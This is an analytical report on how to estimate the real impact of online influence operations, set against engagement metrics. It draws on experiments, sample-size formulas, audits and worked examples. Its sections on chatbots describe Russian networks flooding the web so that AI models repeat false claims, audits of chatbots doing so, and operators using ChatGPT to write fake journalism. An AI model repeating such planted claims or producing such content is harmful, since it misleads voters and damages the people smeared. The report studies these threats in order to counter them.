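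The best evidence in favour of engagement comes from the same research group. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, studied 2,226 results from advertising experiments at Meta, where Moakler works, covering purchases, items added to a shopping cart, page views and similar actions. The industry often credits an advertisement with every such action by someone who clicked on it in the previous seven days. This count overstated the true effect by a third on average, and it explained only 19 per cent of the variation in the true effect per dollar. But it ranked campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect).

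The group then trained a model to predict the true effect from the click-based count and other information about each campaign, and the share of variation explained rose to 88 per cent. A biased proxy can become a good one after enough experiments. The model explained 37 per cent of the variation when trained on 50 results and 81 per cent when trained on 1,600. It was less accurate for advertisers that were not in the training data, explaining 72 per cent. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on real influence campaigns, and a new operator would not be in the training data.

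The count in that study also includes part of the outcome it is used to predict, because it covers only people who clicked and then did what the advertiser wanted. The data had no totals for clicks or likes alone. Nobody can count the people who clicked on a false story and then changed their minds, so the result is most relevant to operations that seek an action a website can record, such as a donation, a sign-up or a download.

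*Engagement on Facebook When it Matters* (2014), an older Facebook marketing paper, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that clicks can be a strong sign of success when the aim is a direct response online, but cites research by the measurement company Nielsen that found very little correlation between clicks and either extra sales in shops or brand awareness. Facebook had an interest in telling advertisers not to worry about low click rates, but the finding on awareness is still relevant because the aim of most influence operations is closer to awareness than to a purchase.

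Clicks may not even lead to the next step on the same platform. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes four advertisements on X that urged followers of misinformation accounts to follow reliable health sources. The advertisements got 296 clicks from 28,582 views, and one did significantly better than the rest, but people did not change which accounts they followed.

### Likes, shares and political persuasion

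During the 2020 American election, the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, was famous for its viral videos. Priorities USA, a Democratic campaign organisation, wanted to know whether popularity on Twitter could replace its own testing. According to TheWrap's *Lincoln Project Ads Failed to Turn Battleground State Republicans Into Biden Voters*, Priorities USA showed each of five videos to 683 people and compared their voting intentions with those of people who saw none. The most viral video, with over 116,000 retweets and 210,000 likes, persuaded people least. Fox News' *Ben Shapiro calls The Lincoln Project an 'incredible grift'* quotes a correlation of −0.3 between Twitter engagement and persuasion.

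Five videos are too few to show that viral advertisements persuade less, though that figure is often taken to mean this. The 95 per cent interval for a correlation of −0.3 runs from about −0.93 to 0.79 with so small a sample, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The Lincoln Project's co-founder Reed Galen also said that its noisiest videos had targeted Donald Trump and his staff, not swing voters, and nobody tested whether those videos had the intended effect on Trump.

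Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* reports a larger test, which also found that engagement did not predict changes in opinion. It compared clicks, likes, shares and viewing time on Facebook for 18 videos on progressive causes with the results of randomised experiments on about 10,000 people. Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, a trade-press account, adds that more views sometimes went with less persuasion. Swayable sells such experiments, so it benefits if engagement is a poor substitute for them. Eighteen videos are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

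In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) provide stronger evidence because they changed engagement themselves. They paid Facebook to show posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to about a million users. The posts were identical except for the comments underneath: none, two supportive, two opposing, or one of each, all written by real users. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the rate of reactions, new comments and shares by about 43 per cent and the rate of link clicks by 15 per cent. Supportive comments had little effect on either rate.

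In a separate survey experiment with the same material, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent. A campaign manager who chose the version with the most engagement would have chosen the one that reduced support. Because the two experiments had different participants, they do not show that the users who clicked were the ones who changed their minds. They do suggest that an influence operation could damage an organisation by posting hostile comments under its posts, while the organisation's engagement figures improved.

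Engagement metrics also cannot show when content backfires, because view counts cannot be negative. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos by pro-China influencers, some included Chinese state media, and some had only non-political videos. Participants who could skip videos spent about as long watching the state media as the influencers. The influencers made them more favourable to China, while the state media made them less favourable.

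On the real TikTok, the influencers' videos did better than the state media videos on almost every measure. About 10 per cent of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5 per cent of the state media videos. Public counts therefore ranked the two kinds of content correctly in this case, though viewing time in the experiment did not. An analyst relying on the counts would still have concluded that state media was helping China a little less than influencers were, when it was in fact harming China.

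Expert judgement is not a good replacement for engagement either. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) summarises a study in which campaign professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock analysed 146 experiments on 617 political advertisements, with over 500,000 participants. They found small but meaningful differences in persuasiveness, which common theories of effective advertising predicted poorly. An investigator who watches a fake video and calls it "highly persuasive" is making the same kind of guess about its effect.

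### Designing a test

To find out whether engagement predicts persuasion, a researcher needs many messages as well as many people. The researcher tests each message in its own randomised experiment, then compares the measured effects with the engagement the messages received on a platform. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes about 85 messages. Noise from small experiments also makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in the measured effects is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35.

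Testing whether a campaign had an effect requires a comparison with people who did not see it. The most reliable method is a random holdout, in which the platform withholds the content from randomly chosen users. In Meta's advertising experiments, the median holdout was 10 per cent of the target audience. The analyst compares the whole holdout group with everyone else in the target audience, including those who never saw the content, because the people who did see it are not a random selection.

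When outsiders buy advertisements to run such a test, the platform's software may start showing each version to a different kind of user. To limit this, Donati and Song split their budget evenly, launched all versions together, limited each user to one view and set the advertisements to maximise reach instead of engagement. They also hid new comments so that participants could not influence one another. Such influence is hard to prevent in a real campaign. If people in the holdout hear a false story from friends who saw it, the difference between the groups will understate the effect.

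With staggered exposure, everyone eventually gets the same treatment, but at different times. A platform removing a network's posts could start in some randomly chosen regions a week before the others, and survey people in both groups. The second group is needed because a before-and-after comparison also picks up unrelated changes, as eBay's experiment shows. Clicks from the search engine MSN were 5.6 per cent lower after eBay stopped advertising there. Blake and colleagues then used clicks from Google, where the advertisements continued, to separate the effect of stopping them from seasonal shifts in shopping.

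Researchers can use an encouragement design when they cannot control what people see. They give a randomly chosen group of participants a reason to look at the content, then let them decide whether to do so. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months before and after the 2024 election. The strongest encouragement was nine quizzes that each paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' videos. People who took the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator and adopted more liberal policy views.

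The creators who rarely mentioned politics shifted policy views about as much as the mainly political ones, although they made far fewer political videos. Participants also rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy. Counting political posts or their views would not have shown that the two groups had similar effects.

Encouragement can have side effects. The quizzes also raised total time on social media by about 10 per cent, and people paid to follow entirely non-political creators became more conservative, probably because they saw more right-leaning content elsewhere. Because Chmel and colleagues had included this non-political group, they could separate that side effect from the progressive creators' influence. They could not have done so by comparing the progressive creators' followers only with people who got no encouragement.

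Natural experiments rely on an event that changes exposure for reasons unrelated to opinion. One study used the drop in Russian trolling on Russian public holidays to look for changes in the betting odds for each American presidential candidate. The event must affect the outcome only through exposure, which is hard to guarantee when other news falls on the same day. Betting odds are also a forecast of votes, so they can change without any voter changing their mind.

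### How many people a test needs

The required sample depends mainly on the size of the effect. For a yes-or-no question with two equal groups,

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes without and with the campaign. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, or "power", of detecting one that does. For a change from 50 to 51 per cent, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 people in each group. An effect half as large needs four times the sample.

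| Change from 50% | People per group | If the campaign reaches only half the exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,560 | 6,270 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 15.7 million |

By this formula, the Lincoln Project test, with 683 people per video, could reliably detect only shifts of about 7.6 points or more. Few political advertisements have effects nearly that large.

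Putting 10 per cent of users in the holdout raises the sample needed to detect a one-point change from 78,500 people in total to about 218,000. Asking the same people before and after exposure reduces the sample needed, because most of the variation in opinion comes from lasting differences between people. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, about 14,100 people per group are enough to detect a one-point change.

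Even very large experiments can be inconclusive. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. The intervals were wide because individual purchases vary so much, with a standard deviation often ten times the average, while an advertisement costs very little per person.

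An invented example shows how this happens. A shop's customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit. It spends 20 cents per person advertising to a million people and withholds the advertisement from another million. The experiment measures the extra sales per person to within about 28 cents either way, or 14 cents of profit. That is 70% of the 20-cent cost, so the estimated return on the advertising is uncertain by about 70 percentage points in each direction. The shop could not tell whether it had made a healthy profit or lost half the money it spent on the advertisement.

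Opinions vary less than purchases, but a single campaign may have tiny effects, so the same difficulty arises. A test with 1,000 people per group that finds no difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Like Eady and colleagues' Twitter study, it can't rule out a small shift, so researchers should publish the confidence interval as well as reporting that the result was insignificant.

### Ethical limits

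An experiment with propaganda may leave some participants believing it. Incerti and colleagues told people in advance that they might see content from the Chinese government, let them decline, and afterwards explained the study and offered opposing viewpoints. The warning probably made participants more suspicious than ordinary TikTok users. All the groups received the warning, so they can be compared fairly, but the effects might differ in a real feed.

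Donati and Song did not tell Facebook users that they were in an experiment, which made their behaviour more natural but ruled out individual consent. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and the comments were genuine ones from other users. The same secrecy would be much harder to justify for a fabricated video or a false polling date. A correction after the election cannot restore a missed vote, so researchers should test such material only with consenting participants, about an invented election, and correct it immediately.

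Testing for small effects makes the problem worse because it requires far more people. In a study of a few thousand people, Chmel and colleagues found that following the mainly political creators made participants several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Detecting a change of 0.1 points would mean showing the material to 3.9 million people, enough to affect a real election if the effect turned out larger than expected. Withholding content that is already circulating from some users avoids adding to anyone's exposure, but the platform must still leave it up for everyone else during the test. That is hard to defend once the platform knows the content is false and dangerous.

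## Finding harm that engagement does not show

Low engagement usually means an operation has failed. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes AI-assisted campaigns that mass-produced low-quality, provocative posts and got hardly any visible response. But content that gets little engagement can still do damage if it reaches an editor, an official, a chatbot's search results or the person it attacks. Anyone who suspects hidden harm should say how it would have happened, what evidence it would have left, and what finding would count against it.

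### Press reports and official denials

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two operations that used ChatGPT and placed material in real news outlets. Russians ran the first in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They apparently used an invented woman called Mia Clark to control a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center. The institute's local employees do not seem to have known who they were working for.

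*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes some of the operation's fakes. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operation released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

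Another story began with an email that got no public engagement because only schools received it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

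OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, its first case at that level. Much of the evidence comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press coverage confirms that a school event happened, but showing that the email caused it would require the school's correspondence. The Polish politician might well have attacked Bandera's admirers that summer anyway.

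The denials are also ambiguous evidence of how far a rumour has spread. Johnson writes that they tend to come when a story has grown so big that the authorities must respond. But a government may also deny a rumour about drinking water within hours, even if few people have heard it, because panic would be dangerous. An analyst could check whether the Bolivian clip caused alarm by looking for a jump in calls to the water company or in sales of bottled water before the denial. If neither rose, the clip probably caused no panic, and the main harm was the time officials spent responding to it.

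The second operation, from Iran, pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. Between July 2025 and October 2026, almost 100 of these articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI gave the comments a two and the articles a four, so an analyst who looked only at the comments would have missed the more successful part of the operation.

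It is much less clear how many people read the articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but most followers of a page never see a given article. The articles often drew few comments or reactions. Not every outlet chose to publish them. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles under four of the false names, but one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anybody can publish without staff review.

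The two operations used AI differently. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports, and the institute's staff produced most of its published research themselves. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for real outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

Analysts can check whether the press picked up the content by searching news archives for the false names and distinctive phrases, putting the results in date order, and asking the outlets how many people opened each page. They can reject the suspicion of hidden harm if the pages had few readers, no other outlet or official repeated the claims, and any official decision that seems to follow from the claims was already under way.

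### Chatbots that repeat a false story

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, two videos on X showed a man claiming that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. The account used the name of a former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had been a great teacher. Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence.

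YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) traces the usual audience figure for the deepfake, 850,000 views in 24 hours, to the threat intelligence company Alethea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives the figure as 850,000 people rather than views. Shalev's partisan newsletter *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (2026) reports that some of the early activity was fake, with fifteen bots sharing the accusation at once before a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up.

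The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the claim. X suspended the account that had posted the videos, but the suspension does not correct answers on other companies' products.

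Chatbots with web access base many of their answers on pages they find. For a new or obscure claim, the only pages may be those that promote it, a gap that researchers call a data void. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argues that a chatbot gives a story the authority of an answer and helps it reach far more people than a social media post could. The first part is plausible, but she has no figures for the second. The number of people misinformed depends on two quantities:

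people given the false answer = people who ask × share of answers that repeat the claim.

Audits estimate the share of answers that are false, but only the AI companies know how many people ask. If 10,000 people had asked about the accusation that morning and half the answers had repeated it, 5,000 people would have received a false answer. If only 200 had asked, the number would have been 100.

The audits also disagree widely about that share. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories linked to a Russian network. It put each story to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from a "malign actor" for disinformation. The chatbots repeated the stories 31.75 per cent of the time, according to Lawfare. But a third of the prompts were requests for disinformation, and someone who asks for a false article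 is not misled by receiving it, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often a voter with an honest question would be misinformed.

In March 2025, NewsGuard again tested ten chatbots, this time on 15 falsehoods from the Pravda network, according to Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian opinion site. Decode39 describes the network as nearly 300 websites posing as news outlets. The chatbots repeated false claims in 33 per cent of answers. When asked why Zelenskyy had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of them wrongly confirmed that he had. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with falsehoods so that the models would learn them in training or find them through search.

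*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts on a single day in April 2025. The researchers used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of those answers used the links to support a falsehood.

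The researchers concluded that the chatbots had cited Pravda because little else was available, rather than because Russia had manipulated them. Of the 34 answers with links to Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's own, very specific prompts, and 20 came from prompts that the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no such links.

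That conclusion fits the data, though the study's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times. The two explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes huge numbers of articles on obscure subjects will fill many data voids, and an operator can create a data void by inventing an event that reliable sources have no reason to cover. Decode39 describes a 2026 test in which NewsGuard asked Claude about a made-up report that 450 Ukrainians died every month trying to cross a river into Hungary. Eleven Pravda sites had promoted the claim.

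Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If a model still repeats the claim, it probably learned the claim in training. If the claim appears only when search is on, publishing reliable pages on the subject or filtering sources better should help. Neither result would show what the network's owners intended. That would require evidence such as internal documents.

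A more recent audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compared chatbots' answers with ordinary search results, a comparison that an estimate of harm needs. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than both.

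| Audit | Questions and tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 19 stories, three prompts each, ten chatbots | 31.75% of answers repeated the story |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories, ten chatbots | 33% repeated it |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, four chatbots, eight instances each | 5% supported it |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 stories, two questions each, six chatbots | About 75% debunked it |

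Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour would probably have used a search engine otherwise. If search would have misled them more often, the chatbot reduced the harm, even if it was sometimes wrong. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. If such questions are rare, few people receive the false answers, but Google has not published how many do.

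The good average in NPR's audit is consistent with the bad answers about Talarico. Some of NPR's stories had been circulating for months, and NewsGuard had fact-checked all of them, whereas the Talarico accusation was less than a day old. A useful test would therefore start when a claim appears, ask each chatbot a neutral question about it every hour, and record when the answers become correct. An analyst who also knew how many users asked about the claim during that period could estimate how many received a false answer. If the answers were correct from the first hour, or hardly anybody asked, the claim did little harm through chatbots.

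### Damage to the person attacked

A smear can hurt its target even if the public never believes it. The former pupil, Zyon Lewis, thinks somebody took pictures from his Facebook account to make the videos. He had to explain to a fact-checker that he was not a victim of sexual abuse. The people whose opinion matters most to him might be a few relatives and an employer, and a view count would not distinguish their views from 850,000 others.

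Some influence content is meant for a platform's moderators. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* summarises a case in which OpenAI linked accounts to Chinese law enforcement. The operators had planned to forge documents and to mass-report dissidents, which means filing many complaints about their accounts to get them suspended. If mass reporting works, the most visible change is a fall in the victim's views and likes.

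Harassment can silence journalists too. *The Chilling* (2021), a study for UNESCO by Posetti, Shabbir and colleagues, surveyed journalists around the world. Of the 714 women surveyed, 73 per cent had experienced online violence, and 30 per cent said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media. The journalists chose whether to take part, so those with bad experiences may be overrepresented. But the survey identifies self-censorship, which engagement figures miss because they cannot count the articles and posts that people decide not to write.

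Fraud can do serious damage to a small audience. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports FBI allegations that a man in Oregon and an accomplice took $1.3 million from dozens of women, helped by AI Overviews that supported his claim to be a professional American football player. If there were 50 victims, the average loss was $26,000. The alleged scheme was not an influence operation, but a political operator could use the same technique to make a fake expert look genuine.

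To measure harm to a target, an analyst needs a record from before the attack. For a journalist, this could include the number of threats received, articles published and public events attended each week. For a dissident, it could be account suspensions and how long they took to reverse. If these stay at their usual level and the target reports no distress or extra costs, the attack probably failed. The analyst has to ask the target, because a frightened person may carry on working as before.

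When the target is a candidate, pollsters could ask voters whether they have heard the accusation, include an invented accusation as a control, and compare changes in support between groups likely and unlikely to have seen the real one. Anyone who voted in Texas on 19 October did so before the video appeared, so the smear cannot have changed those votes. The result of the race would not show whether the smear had an effect, because a candidate can win despite a damaging smear or lose for other reasons. Storm-1516 had used the same kind of accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate in 2024, but repeating the tactic does not mean it worked then.

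### Private conversations

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators, based in Cambodia, wrote some messages with ChatGPT and left others to an automated chatbot. They wanted money, but a political operator could hold similar conversations, and the personas in Anthropic's influence-as-a-service case might eventually have been used for them.

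AI can shift opinions considerably in conversations that people have agreed to join, so the main unknown is how many people an operation draws into conversation. An AI company or messaging platform can count how many people replied, how many exchanged more than a few messages, and how many moved to another app. Investigators without access to this data could set up decoy accounts that resemble the intended targets and record who approaches them. Complaints to police or banks can reveal fraud, but few people report that their political views were changed.

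A random sample can also set an upper limit on the size of the hidden audience. Suppose researchers examine the messages of 1,000 randomly chosen members of an online community, with their consent, and find no conversations with the operation's accounts. If a share p of the community had talked with those accounts, the chance of finding no conversations would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The researchers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true share is no higher than about 0.3 per cent.

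In a community of 50,000 people, 0.3 per cent is 150. Even if each of them moved 13 points on a 100-point scale, about the largest average effect in the conversation experiments, the community's average opinion would move by only 0.04 points. The operation could still have seriously harmed one of the 150, but it could not have shifted the community as a whole unless those people persuaded others. The calculation requires access to messages, because people may not realise they have talked to a fake account. It also assumes that deceived people were as willing to take part as everyone else.

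### Belief that manipulation is everywhere

People who expect manipulation may stop believing true information, or dismiss real opponents as bots. The false claims about the Yandex strikes encouraged such dismissals by implying that many supporters of the AfD, Reform UK and Trump were Russian accounts.

Several experiments suggest that warnings can have the first effect. In *Priming and Fake News* (Van Duyn and Collier, 2019), some participants read tweets about fake news by politicians, journalists and other prominent people. They then trusted the media less, and were worse at recognising real news, than participants who had read tweets about another subject. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reported that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think that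 genuine videos were fake.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three had some success in reducing belief in false claims, but they also made people more doubtful of true ones. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) found that Americans who read alarming messages about disinformation became less satisfied with democracy and more supportive of restrictions on speech.

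These survey experiments measured reactions soon after the warning, so the effects may fade, as those of other persuasive messages do. Still, the results justify measuring a warning's harm as well as its benefit. One way is to calculate the gap between belief in true and false items. Suppose a warning cuts belief in false headlines from 30 to 25 per cent, but also cuts belief in true ones from 70 to 60 per cent. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 35, so readers have become more sceptical and worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

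Publicity about a failed operation can cause this harm even if the operation's own posts contribute nothing to it. It can also give the operation an audience, and some operators seek it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes, for example, that Operation Overload flooded fact-checkers with requests to debunk its material.

Researchers can test whether exposing a particular influence campaign backfires. A team with 40 low-impact cases could publish reports on 20 of them, chosen at random, and hold back the other 20 for a month, then compare how often real users post about and search for the false claims in each set. If the published claims gained no more attention than the others, the reports did not spread them. To check the effect on trust, the team could show one of its reports to randomly chosen readers and a report on an unrelated subject to others, then ask both groups about true and false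 news. If belief in true news hardly differs, and the sample is large enough to detect a difference that would matter, the report did not meaningfully damage trust. Cases that involve an immediate danger, such as a false polling date, should be left out of the trial because a month's delay could keep people from voting.

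## Writing the estimate and acting on it

Suppose a network posts AI-generated videos claiming that a candidate for governor plans to close rural hospitals. By election day the videos show 10 million views, and the candidate loses by 40,000 votes. This example is invented, but an analyst can work through a real case in the same order.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fake views | 60% are fake | 4 million human views |
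| Keep the target electorate | A quarter of human views come from the state's voters | 1 million views |
| Convert views to people | Four views per person | 250,000 people |
| Apply the effect | 0.1 to 1 percentage point more of them oppose the candidate | 250 to 2,500 changed opinions |

The effect in the last row is for a person who saw the videos about four times, so multiplying it by the number of views would count repeat viewing twice. It is also a net effect, so a total of 250 could mean that 400 people turned against the candidate and 150 rallied to her. The upper value is a little below the 1.5-point effect of a single false post in the vaccine experiment, and the lower value allows for people who scroll past or soon forget.

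The analyst estimated the fake share from public ratios of likes to views, which is a rough method. If the true share is anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent, the videos reached between 62,500 and 437,500 voters and changed between about 60 and 4,400 opinions. The other two inputs are also uncertain.

| Input | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per person reached | 0.1 to 1 point | 10 | An experiment with these videos |
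| Human share of views | 10 to 70% | 7 | The platform's records of who viewed, and when |
| Views per person | 2 to 8 | 4 | The number of different accounts that saw the videos |
| Share of human views from the electorate | 15 to 35% | 2.3 | Views by region and age |

The result could be anywhere from about 20 to 12,000 if all four inputs were at their extremes, but that is unlikely. If each input's range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale gives a 90 per cent chance that the result is between about 90 and 2,700. The range of 60 to 4,400 is wider than that, so it is cautious enough to report.

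The effect size contributes most to the uncertainty, but it is also the hardest input to measure precisely. An experiment that could detect a shift of 0.1 points would need millions of people, though a smaller one could at least lower the top of the range. The analyst should first ask the platform for its records, which could narrow the estimate of the fake share much more easily. If they confirmed the figure of 60 per cent, the range would shrink to between 250 and 2,500.

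An analyst can sometimes use even a wide range to judge whether the videos decided the election. The candidate lost by 40,000 votes. Even if 4,400 voters switched to her opponent, the margin would move by only 8,800 votes, so the videos almost certainly did not change the result. If she had lost by 3,000, the analyst could not tell whether they did.

The sum covers only the opinions of people who saw the videos on one platform. Suppose the operators also used a real doctor's face, and the doctor received 30 threats while local hospitals had to answer 600 calls from worried patients. The analyst should include these harms in the finding but report them in their own units, because threats can't be converted into votes. If nobody has looked for a harm, the analyst should write "not checked", since readers will take a blank to mean zero.

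### A finding that others can check

According to *On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020), an analyst assessing an effect needs a baseline, a reason to connect the operation with a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience. The invented case has no baseline and no tracking, because the analyst took the effect from experiments on other people. The analyst should state this clearly in the written finding.

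| Part of the finding | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The videos turned some of the state's voters against the candidate |
| Raw count and date | 10 million views on one platform, recorded at noon on election day |
| Fake share and method | 60% (30 to 90%), from likes per view compared with the network's ordinary posts |
| People reached | 250,000 voters (about 60,000 to 440,000), assuming four views each and a quarter of human views from the electorate |
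| Source of the effect size | Experiments on single false posts, reduced for inattention and forgetting; nobody has tested these videos |
| Estimate | 60 to 4,400 changed opinions |
| Other routes to harm | 30 threats to a doctor; 600 calls to hospitals; chatbot answers not checked |
| Confidence | High that the videos did not decide the election; low in any single figure within the range |
| What would change the conclusion | Platform records showing 2 million voters reached, or an experiment finding an effect near 5 points |

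The last row comes from working backwards from the margin of 40,000 votes. To overturn it, the videos would have had to switch 20,000 votes, which is 1 per cent of 2 million people or about 4.6 per cent of 437,500. Readers who doubt the analyst's assumptions can see how wrong those assumptions would have to be before the error mattered.

If the fake share comes from a detector, the entry should also give the detector's error rates.

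### Engagement as an alarm

Views and likes are available within minutes and cost almost nothing to collect. A sudden rise, or a ratio that real audiences seldom produce, is a good reason for someone to review the post. When Romania reran its presidential election in spring 2025, videos by the candidate Victor Ponta received a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes, according to a brief from EDMO (2025), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary viewers could hardly have produced more likes than views. After Ponta's team complained, TikTok reportedly removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that followed him and 157 that had posted identical comments.

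The ratio was a reliable sign of bots, but it couldn't be used to identify who had paid for them. Ponta's team called the likes an attack, and another candidate, Nicușor Dan, had already reported a similar one. If investigators treated fake engagement as proof that a candidate had cheated, anyone could frame a rival by buying them some fake likes.

A person also needs to check what an alarm flags. Suppose a team monitors 10,000 posts a month, of which 20 belong to operations that require a response. An alarm based on unusual engagement flags 16 of the 20, along with about 200 of the other posts (2 per cent). Only 16 of the 216 flagged posts (7 per cent) need a response. That is enough to justify spending half an hour reading each flagged post, but if the team issued a public warning about each one, most of the warnings would be unwarranted.

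The team can use the engagement counts again to decide what to read first, preferably after discounting obvious bots. But it would still miss the four dangerous posts that drew little engagement. To catch those, it needs triggers that don't depend on the counts, such as a false polling date, a threat against a named person, or a claim that an official has repeated.

### How sure to be before acting

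The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let B be the harm that a response prevents if the operation is dangerous, and C the harm that the same response causes if it is not. If p is the probability that the operation is dangerous, a response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose a needless review uses staff time, and a review that catches a dangerous operation prevents 50 times as much harm as that lost time causes. The threshold for a review is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. At 7 per cent, the flagged posts exceed it. A public warning does more harm than a review because it can spread the claim and make people doubt true news. If a needless warning does a third as much harm as a necessary one prevents, the threshold is 25 per cent, so the team should not issue a warning until it has examined the post. Annulling an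 election by mistake throws away millions of valid votes. If that is four times as harmful as letting a distorted result stand, the threshold is 80 per cent.

People will disagree about these weights, but writing them down helps show whether two officials disagree about the weights or about the evidence. Officials also have several possible responses to choose from. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin point out that a quick reply may neutralise a hostile story or give it visibility it would not otherwise have had, while silence may let it become established. They propose comparing each response with the alternatives, including doing nothing. For example, a ministry could ask the platform to remove the fake accounts while preparing a correction that it would publish only if the story spreads.

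### Romania's annulled election

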